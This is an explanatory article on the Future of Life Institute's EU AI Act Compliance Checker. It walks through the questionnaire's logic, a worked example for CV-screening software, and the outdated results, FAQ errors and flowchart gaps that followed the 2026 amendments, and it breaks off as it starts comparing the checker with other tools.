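# The EU AI Act Compliance Checker on artificialintelligenceact.eu and its limits

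## What the checker is, who made it, and the law it interprets

The EU AI Act Compliance Checker is a free online questionnaire about the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. A user ticks answers about an organisation and one of its AI systems, and the form then lists the duties that the law may place on that organisation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with no official role in the EU, built the checker and publishes it on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its website about the Act.

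The Future of Life Institute's homepage, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, advertises an answer in ten minutes, and users don't have to register. Each form covers only one AI system and one role, so a company that sells one AI product and uses two bought from other firms has to complete three. The Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025) is a PDF flowchart of every question and result, last updated on 28 July 2025. Anyone may share it for non-commercial purposes, as long as they don't charge for access.

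### The Institute and its interest in the law

The Future of Life Institute describes itself on its *About us* page as an independent non-profit that works to reduce large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies through grants, education and policy work. On the *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* page, the Institute's team says it built the checker "voluntarily in order to aid the effective implementation of the AI Act", which it believes serves the Institute's mission of keeping AI beneficial and avoiding extreme risks.

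In the spring of 2024, an earlier version of the homepage, also titled *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, presented the checker as a new tool for "European SMEs and startups" (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises). The Institute has since dropped the word "European", which suits the Act's scope, because the law also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use what their AI systems produce. The Institute intended the checker both for small firms that might have legal duties and for those with none that might follow the Act anyway to look more trustworthy. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), who tested twelve such tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, point out that small companies and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to work out what the Act requires of them.

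The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the law it explains. According to its *EU AI Act* page, the Institute released an open letter from European AI researchers before the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its draft of the Act. It later published a position paper on how to improve the draft. It is listed in the EU's transparency register for lobbying organisations. The news site NEWS.am, relaying a Politico report, credited it with influencing some of the most controversial parts of the Act.

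In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute responded to the Commission's draft rules on enforcement proceedings. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

Users may want to know this, but the form leaves little room for advocacy. Every question in the flowchart cites the article, annex or recital behind it, so readers can check the question against the law.

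### Roles and risk categories in the AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems. It kept the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

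An organisation's duties depend partly on its place in the supply chain. The user of the checker picks one of six roles, which the flowchart defines in the Act's own language. In plainer words, with invented examples, they are:

| Role | Who holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name | A software firm that sells a CV-ranking tool under its own brand |
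| Deployer | Whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes | An employer that ranks applicants with that tool |
| Importer | A person or company in the EU that brings to market an AI system bearing the name of someone outside it | A Dublin company that launches an American firm's tool in Europe |
| Distributor | Anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available in the EU | A reseller of business software |
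| Product manufacturer | Whoever sells an AI system together with their own product and under their own name | A lift maker whose lifts contain an AI safety component |
| Authorised representative | Someone in the EU who has accepted a provider's written mandate to carry out its duties | A compliance firm acting for a provider in Canada |

An organisation can hold several of these roles at once. If the employer in the table also sold its own tool, it would be both a provider and a deployer, and would have to complete the form once for each role.

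The other thing that matters is what the AI does. The Institute gives the usual summary on the form's page, which has four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act prohibits certain practices outright. Examples are social scoring, manipulation through subliminal techniques, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **High risk.** These systems are legal, but they carry the heaviest duties short of a ban, covering matters such as risk assessment, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I of the Act), or because of a sensitive use such as hiring, education or law enforcement (Annex III).
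- **Limited risk.** The duties here are about transparency. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, for example, and there are similar rules for deepfakes and other synthetic content.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and video games are the standard examples, and companies can use them freely.

This picture is useful but too simple, because one system can have duties from more than one level. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* page has the same four levels, with chatbots under transparency and recruitment higher up the scale. But if a chatbot interviews job applicants and scores them, its provider can have high-risk duties because the system is used in hiring, and a transparency duty because it talks directly to people. The flowchart allows for this by sending users with high-risk systems on to the transparency questions, so they can end up with duties from both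 sets. The number of levels is also a matter of presentation, since the Institute counts three on its homepage and four on the checker's page.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, fall outside the four levels. They include the large language models behind chatbots, and Article 53 of the Act gives their providers separate duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train the model, though the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, document adversarial testing, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity (Çelebi, 2025, *The EU’s sweeping AI law is about to take full effect*, on the technology site Dataconomy). A company that trains a model and also sells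 a chatbot built on it may have duties for both.

The Institute's page for the form gives three widely different estimates of how many AI systems are high-risk. The Commission expected 5–15% of applications to face stricter rules. In a survey of 113 EU AI startups, 33% thought their own systems would count as high-risk. The organisation appliedAI reviewed 106 systems in use at companies and judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk. It could not classify the other 40%, which were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. These unclear cases are probably the best argument for having a checker, but they are also a reason to be cautious about one, because a short form is unlikely to settle cases that specialists left open.

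### The legal status of a result

A result from the checker has no legal force. The Future of Life Institute states on the form's page and in the flowchart, "We are in no way affiliated with the European Union." Near the top of the form's page, it also writes, "we recommend that you seek professional legal advice and follow national guidance", and on the homepage it says that "our tool is a simplification". The European Commission's *Legal notice* is more explicit, describing the information on the Commission's own AI Act site as "not professional or legal advice". The Institute's page does not use that wording.

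The checker words some results cautiously and others firmly. In the Future of Life Institute's flowchart, the result for a user who appears to fall outside the law is "Your system is likely outside of the scope of the EU AI Act", and the result for a banned practice is "Your system may be prohibited under the EU AI Act". The flowchart states duties without this hedging; for example, the provider of a high-risk system "must comply" with Article 16. The firm statements are no more reliable than the cautious ones, because both depend on the same boxes the user ticked.

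Those boxes record the user's own judgements, beginning with whether the product is an AI system at all. The form opens with the Act's definition (roughly, a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions) but has no question to test whether the product meets it, so the user has to decide. Tao and colleagues see this as a tension in compliance checkers generally, because the tools make the law easier to approach but leave liability and interpretation with the person filling in the form.

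A wrong answer can be expensive. Suppose a provider decides that its recruitment software performs only a narrow procedural task, such as filing applications by department, and so is not high-risk even though Annex III lists hiring. According to the flowchart, the provider must document that assessment and give it to the national authorities on request. If a market surveillance authority disagrees, the high-risk requirements apply and the provider may face a fine. A saved copy of the checker's result might help show how the provider reasoned, but it does not bind the authority.

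### Why people take it for an official tool

The website could be mistaken for an official one because its name is nearly the same as the law's and its address ends in .eu. Any organisation established in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway can register a .eu address, as can any resident or citizen of those countries, under the rules in EURid's *Who can register a .eu (or its variants in other scripts) domain*. The European Commission's *The Europa domain* requires all Commission sites to be on europa.eu.

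Journalists have also mistaken the checker for an EU tool. In July 2025 TechRepublic's *New EU AI Act Compliance Guide Released* directed companies to "the EU's accompanying compliance checker", and Çelebi used the same phrase. SC Magazine UK's *EU Targets High-Risk AI With Compliance Tool* repeated the story, with TechRepublic as its source. All three mentioned the checker alongside an "AI Act Explorer" that the EU had supposedly just launched.

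But the Commission did not open its own information platform until early October, according to Deloitte's *The EU AI Act*. The Institute's homepage had offered an AI Act Explorer and a Compliance Checker since at least spring 2024, so the reporters had almost certainly found the Institute's tools.

The European Commission later used the same names for its own tools. *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* announced a Compliance Checker and an AI Act Explorer, and the Commission now introduces its form as "the official AI Act Compliance Checker". Anyone unsure which tool produced a result can check the web address.

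### Data, copies and number of users

Companies may hesitate to describe an unreleased product on another organization's website. Users give the checker less information than many rival tools require, because its questions are tick-boxes and it has no field for describing the system. The Future of Life Institute says its servers store a user's answers and email address only if the user asks for the results by email. The Institute promises not to share the data and to delete it on request, and it suggests that people who want to stay anonymous use an email address that doesn't identify them.

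Other websites can link to the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* or embed it. The Institute prefers links because an embedded copy can be awkward on mobile phones and adds cookies and scripts to visitors' devices. The embeddable version names the Institute as publisher and then goes straight to the questions. The recommendation to seek legal advice and the statement about the EU appear only on the Institute's own page, so someone who finds the form on a consultancy's website could easily miss both.

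The company Citadel AI supplied a Japanese translation. The website's menu also lists French, German and Spanish versions, as seen on pages such as Uuk's *The AI Act* (2021).

The published usage figures measure website traffic, not completed questionnaires. The Institute reports more than 150,000 users a month for the whole website, which also has the full text of the Act, guides for businesses and a newsletter. Tao and colleagues attribute this number to the checker itself. They also attribute an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026 to the checker, citing the traffic-analysis company Similarweb. Their reference is to Similarweb's tool for checking websites, and Similarweb's *Visits* documentation defines the measure as an estimate of all visits to a domain, on desktop and mobile combined. The 344,000 is therefore most likely an estimate for the entire site as well, with one person's repeat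 visits counted separately.

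## How the questions lead to a list of duties

The checker works as a decision tree. The Future of Life Institute's flowchart has fifteen questions in four blocks: the organisation's role (E1 to E3), whether the AI system is high-risk (HR1 to HR6), whether the organisation has a relevant link to the EU (S1), and rules for particular kinds of system (R1 to R5). No user sees all fifteen, because each answer determines the next question.

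Some answers also produce a result, which can be a duty, a change of status or an exit. A duty, such as "AI Literacy", goes on the user's list. A change of status affects what follows. Once a system is "High-risk", for example, its provider has the duties in Article 16 and its deployer has those in Article 26. An exit means the Act probably doesn't apply, or very little of it does.

### The organisation's role

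In E1 the user picks one of the six roles from Article 3. Providers and deployers immediately receive the AI literacy duty in Article 4, whatever their system does. The flowchart describes it as a duty to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The law has been milder since July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires organisations to take measures to support AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level.

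Authorised representatives finish at E1. Their result refers them to Article 22 for high-risk systems and Article 54 for general-purpose models. Until April 2025 the form treated them as providers, according to the changelog on the Future of Life Institute's page.

Providers, deployers, importers and distributors go on to E2, which covers three changes to a system: putting a different name or trademark on it, changing its intended purpose, and modifying it substantially. The question rests on Article 25, under which a company can become a provider without having developed anything. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the amended provision, has three such cases:

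- A company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.
- It gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that buys a general chatbot and sets it to score job applicants would be an example.

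All three cases involve a high-risk system, so E2 alone cannot determine the result. In April 2025, the Institute moved the high-risk questions forward so that the form could establish earlier who becomes a provider. In the flowchart, "Become a Provider" accompanies the high-risk result and applies to "all others", meaning everyone who is not already a provider. Read literally, that includes a deployer that has changed nothing. The Institute presumably didn't intend this, since R5 is only for deployers of high-risk systems.

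E2 also covers changes made by companies further down the supply chain. A provider that reports such a change receives the "Handover" duty. It is no longer the provider of the modified system, but it has to give the new provider information, materials and access. The amended Article 25 lists these in more detail, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

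Product manufacturers skip E2 and go to E3. If they sell the AI system with their product under their own name, or put it into service under that name later, they continue to HR6. Otherwise the result is "Out of scope". HR6 is about whether the AI is a safety component in one of twelve kinds of product, such as lifts, toys or medical devices. If it is, and the system is high-risk, the manufacturer counts as its provider. If none of the twelve applies, the checker lists a duty to comply with Recitals 47 and 166, although recitals explain a law and do not create duties of their own.

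### High-risk status

For everyone else, the next block follows the two routes to high-risk status in Article 6: product safety law and sensitive uses.

HR1 lists the products in Section B of Annex I, including cars, tractors, aircraft, ships' equipment and railways. These sectors have their own approval rules, and the Act mostly leaves AI to be regulated under those rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that few of the Act's articles apply directly to such products. The flowchart has a "High-risk Exception" exit for them, but the condition printed beside it refers to the Section A questions, apparently by mistake.

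HR2 lists the products in Section A, where the Act's high-risk duties do apply. The list has the same twelve products as HR6 and still includes machinery, which the Digital Omnibus on AI has since moved to Section B. Users who tick any of them need to answer HR3, on third-party conformity assessment.

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. Manufacturers can often carry it out themselves, but for some products EU law requires an independent body to test, inspect or certify the product before it goes on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk by this route only if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. A toymaker would therefore have to consult the EU's toy safety law before answering HR3.

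According to the hint beside HR3, a manufacturer with a legal right to opt out of the outside assessment can also answer "No". That advice now looks doubtful, because under the amended Article 43 a product's high-risk status is separate from its maker's choice of procedure. A "No" leads to HR4, since a product can still have a sensitive use.

HR4 lists the eight areas of Annex III:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
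- education and vocational training
- employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment
- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

These are only headings, and the annex lists specific uses under each. A tool that translates a company's staff newsletter, for instance, relates to employment but is not a listed use. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq about the European Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

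A user who ticks one of the eight areas still has a way out, through the exemption in Article 6(3). HR5 asks whether the system poses a significant risk of harm to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. That sounds like an open question, but the hint turns it into a test with four conditions, any one of which is enough for a "No". The examples here are invented:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a standard format.
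- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished job advert.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. It might flag a recruiter who has started marking more harshly than usual.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating CVs before a recruiter reads them.

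The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Profiling roughly means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. According to the hint, users whose system profiles people should answer "Yes".

A provider that answers "No" receives the "Notify NCA" (national competent authority) duty. It must document its assessment, and it must register the system in an EU database before marketing it. The Digital Omnibus on AI shortened the registration entry but kept both requirements.

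HR4 and HR5 probably require the most judgement of any questions in the form. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, so anyone who used the checker before then had to answer both questions without that guidance.

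### The link to the EU

S1 applies the territorial rules in Article 2, and users see only the options for their role. Providers are in scope if they place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Deployers are in scope if they are in the EU. Organisations outside the EU can also be in scope if people in the EU use their system's output. A bank in Toronto that scores loan applicants for its Paris branch would have to tick that option.

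Answering "None of the above" leads to the result "Out of scope". By then the checker has already given a provider or deployer the AI literacy duty, but the final result seems to omit it. Tao and colleagues ran the checker for the provider of a research-only model and found no directive words, such as "must", "should" or "need", in the resulting report.

### Rules for particular kinds of system

If a provider ticks the option for general-purpose models in S1, the checker lists the duties in Article 53, with a note that high-risk duties "may apply directly or indirectly under Recital 85". Tao and colleagues criticise this note because it gives users no way to find out whether those duties apply.

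R1 then identifies the models with systemic risk, whose providers also have the duties in Article 55. It uses the two tests mentioned earlier, the training threshold of 10^25 operations and designation by the Commission. Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the threshold in about twelve days. The flowchart presents the threshold as conclusive, but under Article 51 reaching it creates a presumption that the provider can contest.

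R2 covers the exclusions in Article 2. Two of them end the questionnaire: exclusively military use, and use by foreign public authorities or international organisations for law enforcement and judicial cooperation. Under the Act, the second exclusion applies only if the cooperation is with the EU or its member states and includes adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

Users who tick research, open source or personal use receive a note and carry on to R3, because these exclusions are only partial:

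- Research and development is generally exempt until the system goes on the market or into service. Article 2 does not extend this to testing in real-world conditions, a limit that the flowchart omits.
- An open-source component is exempt until a provider markets it, or puts it into service, as part of a system that is high-risk, prohibited, general-purpose or subject to transparency duties.
- The exclusion for personal use frees private individuals from the duties of deployers. It does nothing for the company that made the system.

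R3 lists the practices that Article 5 prohibits, which also include predictive policing, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and expanding facial recognition databases. The options are only a few words long, with a link to the full definitions. Ticking any of them gives the result "Prohibited". If none applies, importers and distributors are finished, while providers and deployers continue to R4, which covers transparency.

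R4 is a good example of how the role chosen in E1 shapes the result, because providers and deployers see different options:

| What the system does | Who sees the option | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Interacts directly with people | Provider | Article 50(1) |
| Generates synthetic audio, images, video or text | Provider | Article 50(2) |
| Recognises emotions or categorises people biometrically | Deployer | Article 50(3) |
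| Creates deepfakes | Deployer | Article 50(4) |
| Generates or manipulates text published to inform the public | Deployer | Article 50(4) |

Only deployers of high-risk systems reach R5. If they are public bodies, or private organisations providing public services, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before using the system. The flowchart makes an exception for critical infrastructure. It doesn't describe what the assessment should contain, but the Digital Omnibus on AI requires the AI Office, part of the Commission, to develop a template questionnaire for it.

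### An example: CV-screening software

Suppose a startup sells CV-screening software in the EU under its own name. The software profiles applicants by predicting how well each would do in the job, and recruiters see a ranked list. The startup built it without training a general-purpose model of its own. It would answer eleven of the fifteen questions:

| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
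| E1, role | Provider | AI literacy duty (Article 4) |
| E2, modifications | None | Go to HR1 |
| HR1, Section B products | None | Go to HR2 |
| HR2, Section A products | None | Go to HR4 |
| HR4, sensitive areas | Employment | Go to HR5 |
| HR5, significant risk | Yes, because it profiles people | High-risk, so provider duties (Article 16) |
| S1, link to the EU | Places AI systems on the EU market | Go to R1 |
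| R1, systemic risk | None | Go to R2 |
| R2, exclusions | None | Go to R3 |
| R3, prohibited practices | None | Go to R4 |
| R4, transparency | None | End |

The startup could most easily go wrong at HR5. Its system carries out profiling, so the exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't apply, even if the ranking only prepares a decision that a recruiter makes. The recruiter's involvement doesn't change the classification either, because the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems and not as a reason to classify them differently, according to the commentary on Mondaq. If the startup answered "No" anyway, its list would include the "Notify NCA" duty instead of the duties in Article 16.

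With the correct answer, the startup has two duties. It must support its staff's AI literacy, and it "must comply with Article 16 obligations". That phrase covers a great deal of work. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 16*, a copy of the provision on the same website, has twelve points, and the first is to meet all the requirements in another section of the Act. Those include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 to 15). The startup must also:

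- run a quality management system
- keep the required documentation, and any system logs under its control
- put its name and contact address on the software or in the accompanying documents
- complete a conformity assessment before the software goes on the market, then sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking
- register in the EU database
- correct problems, inform those concerned, and demonstrate compliance if an authority asks
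- meet EU accessibility requirements

Eleven of the flowchart's sixteen duties are equally brief and do little more than name an article. The web form may be more helpful, because the Institute added a full description of high-risk providers' duties to it in July 2025. Even so, in one test case, a provider of CV-screening software, Tao and colleagues found that the checker covered Article 16 but none of Articles 9 to 15. They argue that a few questions cannot reliably test such requirements, which depend on evidence about a company's data, logs, security controls and internal processes.

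The startup would have to look elsewhere for several other answers. It probably does not need an outside assessor, because the Digital Omnibus on AI notes that, among Annex III uses, designated assessment bodies are currently relevant only to biometric systems. If it builds on another company's language model, Article 25 requires a written agreement with that supplier about information, technical access and other assistance. As a small company, it can use a simplified form for its technical documentation once the Commission has produced one.

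Article 16 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. If the startup lawfully puts its software on the market before then, the high-risk rules apply only once it makes significant changes to the design. Software intended for public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not its design changes.

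## Where the result can be wrong, incomplete or out of date

The checker is older than the law it interprets. The Institute launched it while the AI Act was still a draft and has corrected it several times since. The changelog on the Future of Life Institute's page therefore gives a good idea of what an old result may have got wrong:

| Date | What the Institute changed | Problem with earlier results |
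|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2024 | Moved the form to the "final draft" of the Act | They reflected an older version of the text |
| 26 March 2024 | Fixed a bug affecting deployers | Deployers did not see their duties under what was then Article 29 (now Article 26) |
| 1 April 2025 | Reordered the questions to prevent bugs in unusual cases | Some users in unusual situations may have received the wrong duties |
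| 15 April 2025 | Added AI literacy and the fundamental rights impact assessment | Both duties were missing |
| 16 April 2025 | Added specific duties for product manufacturers | Manufacturers had no duties of their own on the list |
| 25 April 2025 | Added general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Their providers did not see the extra duties |
| 3 July 2025 | Limited importers' and distributors' duties to high-risk systems | Importers and distributors of ordinary systems saw duties they did not have |

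The form left out the AI literacy duty for just over ten weeks after it took effect on 2 February 2025, even though the duty applied to every provider and deployer. The gap on systemic risk mattered less, because the Institute added that question more than three months before the rules for general-purpose models took effect.

The changelog is also incomplete. It has no entries between 26 March 2024 and 1 April 2025, although the Institute must at some point have replaced the final draft with the official text, which the EU published in July 2024. The lack of a recent entry is therefore weak evidence that the form has not changed, so it helps to note the date when saving a result.

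### The amendments of July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). On 26 August the checker's page still named the 2024 text as its basis and listed no change after 3 July 2025. It also still included a line that national enforcement information would "likely be provided in 2024". The amendments are available elsewhere on the website, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

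The biggest change is to the timetable. The flowchart doesn't give a start date for any duty, so "must comply" looks the same whether a duty applies today or in 2028. The dates are now:

| Result | Start date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025 |
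| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are easy to miss. In September 2026, Tao and colleagues still gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the remaining duties. It is also a mistake to assume that every date moved, because the transparency duties kept their original date, as the law firm COBALT points out. Providers whose systems generate synthetic content had an extension until 2 December 2026 to meet Article 50(2), but only for systems already on the market.

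The amendments also change what several results should contain. The most serious gap is in R3, the question about prohibited practices, where the flowchart has eight options but the European Commission's page on the Act now lists nine practices. The ninth covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

Suppose a startup sells a photo-editing app that can easily undress people in pictures, without adequate safeguards against this. Under the amended Article 5, a provider can break the ban without intending that use if the outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. None of the eight options in R3 describes the app, so the startup would answer "None of the above" and go on to the transparency questions. Its list of obligations would include AI literacy and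 the duty to mark synthetic content, even though the app has been illegal since 2 December 2026.

The test is narrower for users of the app, because a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

Other results are now too strict. The flowchart still shows the AI literacy duty as it was before the Digital Omnibus on AI softened it. The European Union explains in the preamble to the amendments that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies.

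The checker may also show makers of machinery too many duties, because its flowchart still has machinery in Section A. An industrial robot with an AI safety component can therefore come out as high-risk, with all the duties in Article 16. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says machinery was moved to Section B because the machinery regulation and the AI Act might overlap.

The definition of a safety component is now narrower for products that remain in Section A. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone. The flowchart uses the older definition and doesn't include this guidance.

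Under the amended Article 6, needing an outside assessment no longer makes a product high-risk if the assessment is required only for reasons unrelated to health or safety. For example, a wireless smoke alarm might need one solely because it could cause harmless radio interference. Its maker would have to answer "Yes" at HR3, and the flowchart would classify the alarm's AI as high-risk, although Article 6 no longer does so on that basis. More changes may follow, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where Section A product laws already give equivalent protection, so that some of the Act's high-risk duties need not apply in full.

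The "Notify NCA" result is still broadly right, but it refers all providers to national authorities, and some now answer to the AI Office instead. One example would be a company that builds hiring software on a general-purpose model it developed.

A user who wants a second source can try Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act Compliance Matrix*, a chart of the duties for each role, last updated on 20 October 2026 to cover the amendments. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, publishes it, but only members can see the full chart.

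### Fines and article numbers in the FAQ

The FAQ below the form has older problems. Its section on penalties openly relies on "the European Parliament's adopted position", which was a negotiating text. Some of its article numbers also come from a draft:

| Subject | The FAQ | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for a prohibited practice | €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% |
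| Maximum fine for breaching the data governance or transparency requirements for high-risk systems | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Maximum fine for breaching most other duties | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
| Support for small companies | Article 55 | Article 62 |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | Article 69 | Article 95 |

The FAQ therefore overstates some fines and understates others. At least one rival tool, AiActs' *AI-Powered EU AI Act Compliance & Risk Assessment Tool*, gives the current maximum of €35 million or 7%.

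A different error matters more for the small companies that the checker mainly serves. The FAQ gives the maximum fine as the fixed sum or the percentage, "whichever is higher". That is the general rule, but under Article 99(6) the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized enterprises, including startups. If a startup with a turnover of €2 million used a prohibited practice, the maximum fine would be 7% of its turnover, or €140,000. Its founders would conclude from the FAQ that they risked €40 million.

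The Digital Omnibus on AI gives slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, the same protection for most fines, except those for prohibited practices. It also affects the "Handover" result, because a provider can now be fined under Article 99(4) for failing to give the required information and access to a company that has turned its system into a high-risk one.

The wrong article numbers could waste a reader's time. Someone who looks up Article 55 for help with costs will find the duties of companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. The flowchart also has at least one outdated article number. Its "Notify NCA" text cites "Article 6 point 2a" for the exemption now in Article 6(3), although HR5 cites the correct paragraph.

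### The missing question for banks and insurers

R5, the question about fundamental rights impact assessments, leaves out part of Article 27, and updating the checker's dates and numbers would not fix this omission. Besides public bodies and private providers of public services, the article covers any deployer, public or private, that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life or health insurance.

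Take a private bank in Lyon that buys a credit-scoring system and uses it unchanged to decide on consumer loans. It chooses "Deployer" at E1 and reports no modifications at E2. At HR4 it ticks essential services, and at HR5 it answers "Yes" because the system profiles applicants. So far the result is right, and the bank has a high-risk system. (This assumes that the form goes on treating the bank as a deployer, which is a separate problem.)

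In R5, the bank then has to say whether it is a body governed by public law or a private entity providing public services. An ordinary commercial bank would reasonably answer "No". The questionnaire ends, and the impact assessment is not on the list.

The bank does need a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using the system, it must describe how it will use the system, which groups of people may be affected, what harm they could suffer and how staff will oversee the system. It must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Even Recital 96, which the flowchart cites as the source for R5, mentions banks and insurers. The rule does not cover systems that only detect financial fraud, because Annex III excludes them from the entry on credit scoring.

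The bank has time to find the mistake, since the duty starts on 2 December 2027, but it may not look for a duty that is missing from its list. Tao and colleagues warn that mistakes in a checker's result can carry over into a company's documentation, safeguards and deployment decisions. Two more options at R5, one for credit scoring and one for life and health insurance, would solve the problem. To meet the duty, the bank can refer to the relevant parts of any data protection impact assessment it has already carried out under the GDPR instead of repeating them.

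### Two conditions in the printed flowchart

Two other problems appear in the Future of Life Institute's PDF flowchart. The live form may not have them, because a PDF can omit a condition that the software applies.

The "High-risk Exception", which comes after S1, is the exit for Section B products such as cars. But according to the printed condition, users take this exit if they "did not answer 'None of the above'" for HR2 or HR6, the two questions that list Section A products.

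A carmaker may still get the right result indirectly. If it ticks motor vehicles at HR1, it appears to skip HR2 and go straight to S1, so it meets the condition by never answering "None of the above" at HR2.

But the maker of an AI medical device also meets the condition. It ticks medical devices at HR2 and confirms at HR3 that the product needs an outside assessment, so its system is high-risk and Article 16 applies. After S1 it would read that "only Article 112 applies", which contradicts the result it has just received. It would also exit the checker before reaching the questions on prohibited practices and transparency. The maker of a talking toy that needs no outside assessment would exit at the same point, without seeing the transparency duty for AI that interacts directly with people.

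The exit text is incomplete even for carmakers. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, Article 2(2) applies Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 to high-risk systems in Section B products. Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised testing schemes), can also apply once the sector's own law includes the high-risk requirements. Article 60a is new and lets member states allow tests of these products in real-world conditions.

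The flowchart's advice is to monitor Article 112, which mostly concerns the Commission's reviews of the Act. A carmaker would do better to monitor changes to the vehicle approval laws, which will contain the detailed rules for AI in cars. The European Union expects sectoral laws such as these to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "in due course".

The other problem is that the "Become a Provider" result mentioned earlier, as printed, does not depend on whether the organisation has made any of the changes listed in Article 25(1).

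On a literal reading of the flowchart, the bank in Lyon would count as the provider of software it had only bought. It would have to complete a conformity assessment and affix the CE marking, probably without access to the technical information it would need. Because R5 is only for deployers, the bank would also never reach the question about impact assessments.

The most likely explanation is that the printed box lacks a condition referring to E2, the question about modifications. In its changelog for April 2025, the Institute refers only to "certain entities" that become providers.

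Tao and colleagues tested the checker's live form for an online shop that deploys a chatbot, and the report listed the duty in Article 50(2), which both the Act and the flowchart give to providers. The printed "Become a Provider" box can't explain this, because an ordinary shop chatbot is not high-risk. The form may have assigned the duty to the wrong role, or the researchers may have entered an answer that made the shop a provider.

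Outsiders can find faults like these because the Future of Life Institute publishes the form's logic, cites the law beside each question and keeps a public changelog. It also provides an email address for feedback. Tomas Bueno Momcilovic, a researcher at the institute Fortiss, stress-tested the logic for the Future of Life Institute, which doesn't give a date for the test. Users can check the two printed conditions by completing the live form twice with invented answers, once as the provider of an AI medical device and once as an employer using an unmodified hiring tool. If the first result mentions Article 112 or the second classifies the employer as a provider, the live form has the same fault.

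## How it compares with other checkers

Tao and colleagues found 45 AI Act compliance checkers by searching Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store for custom versions of ChatGPT. They excluded tools that were closed to the public, gave only general information, had few users or relied on a draft of the Act. They compared the remaining twelve in what appears to be the first study of its kind.

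The researchers invented six test cases, each with a different expected outcome:

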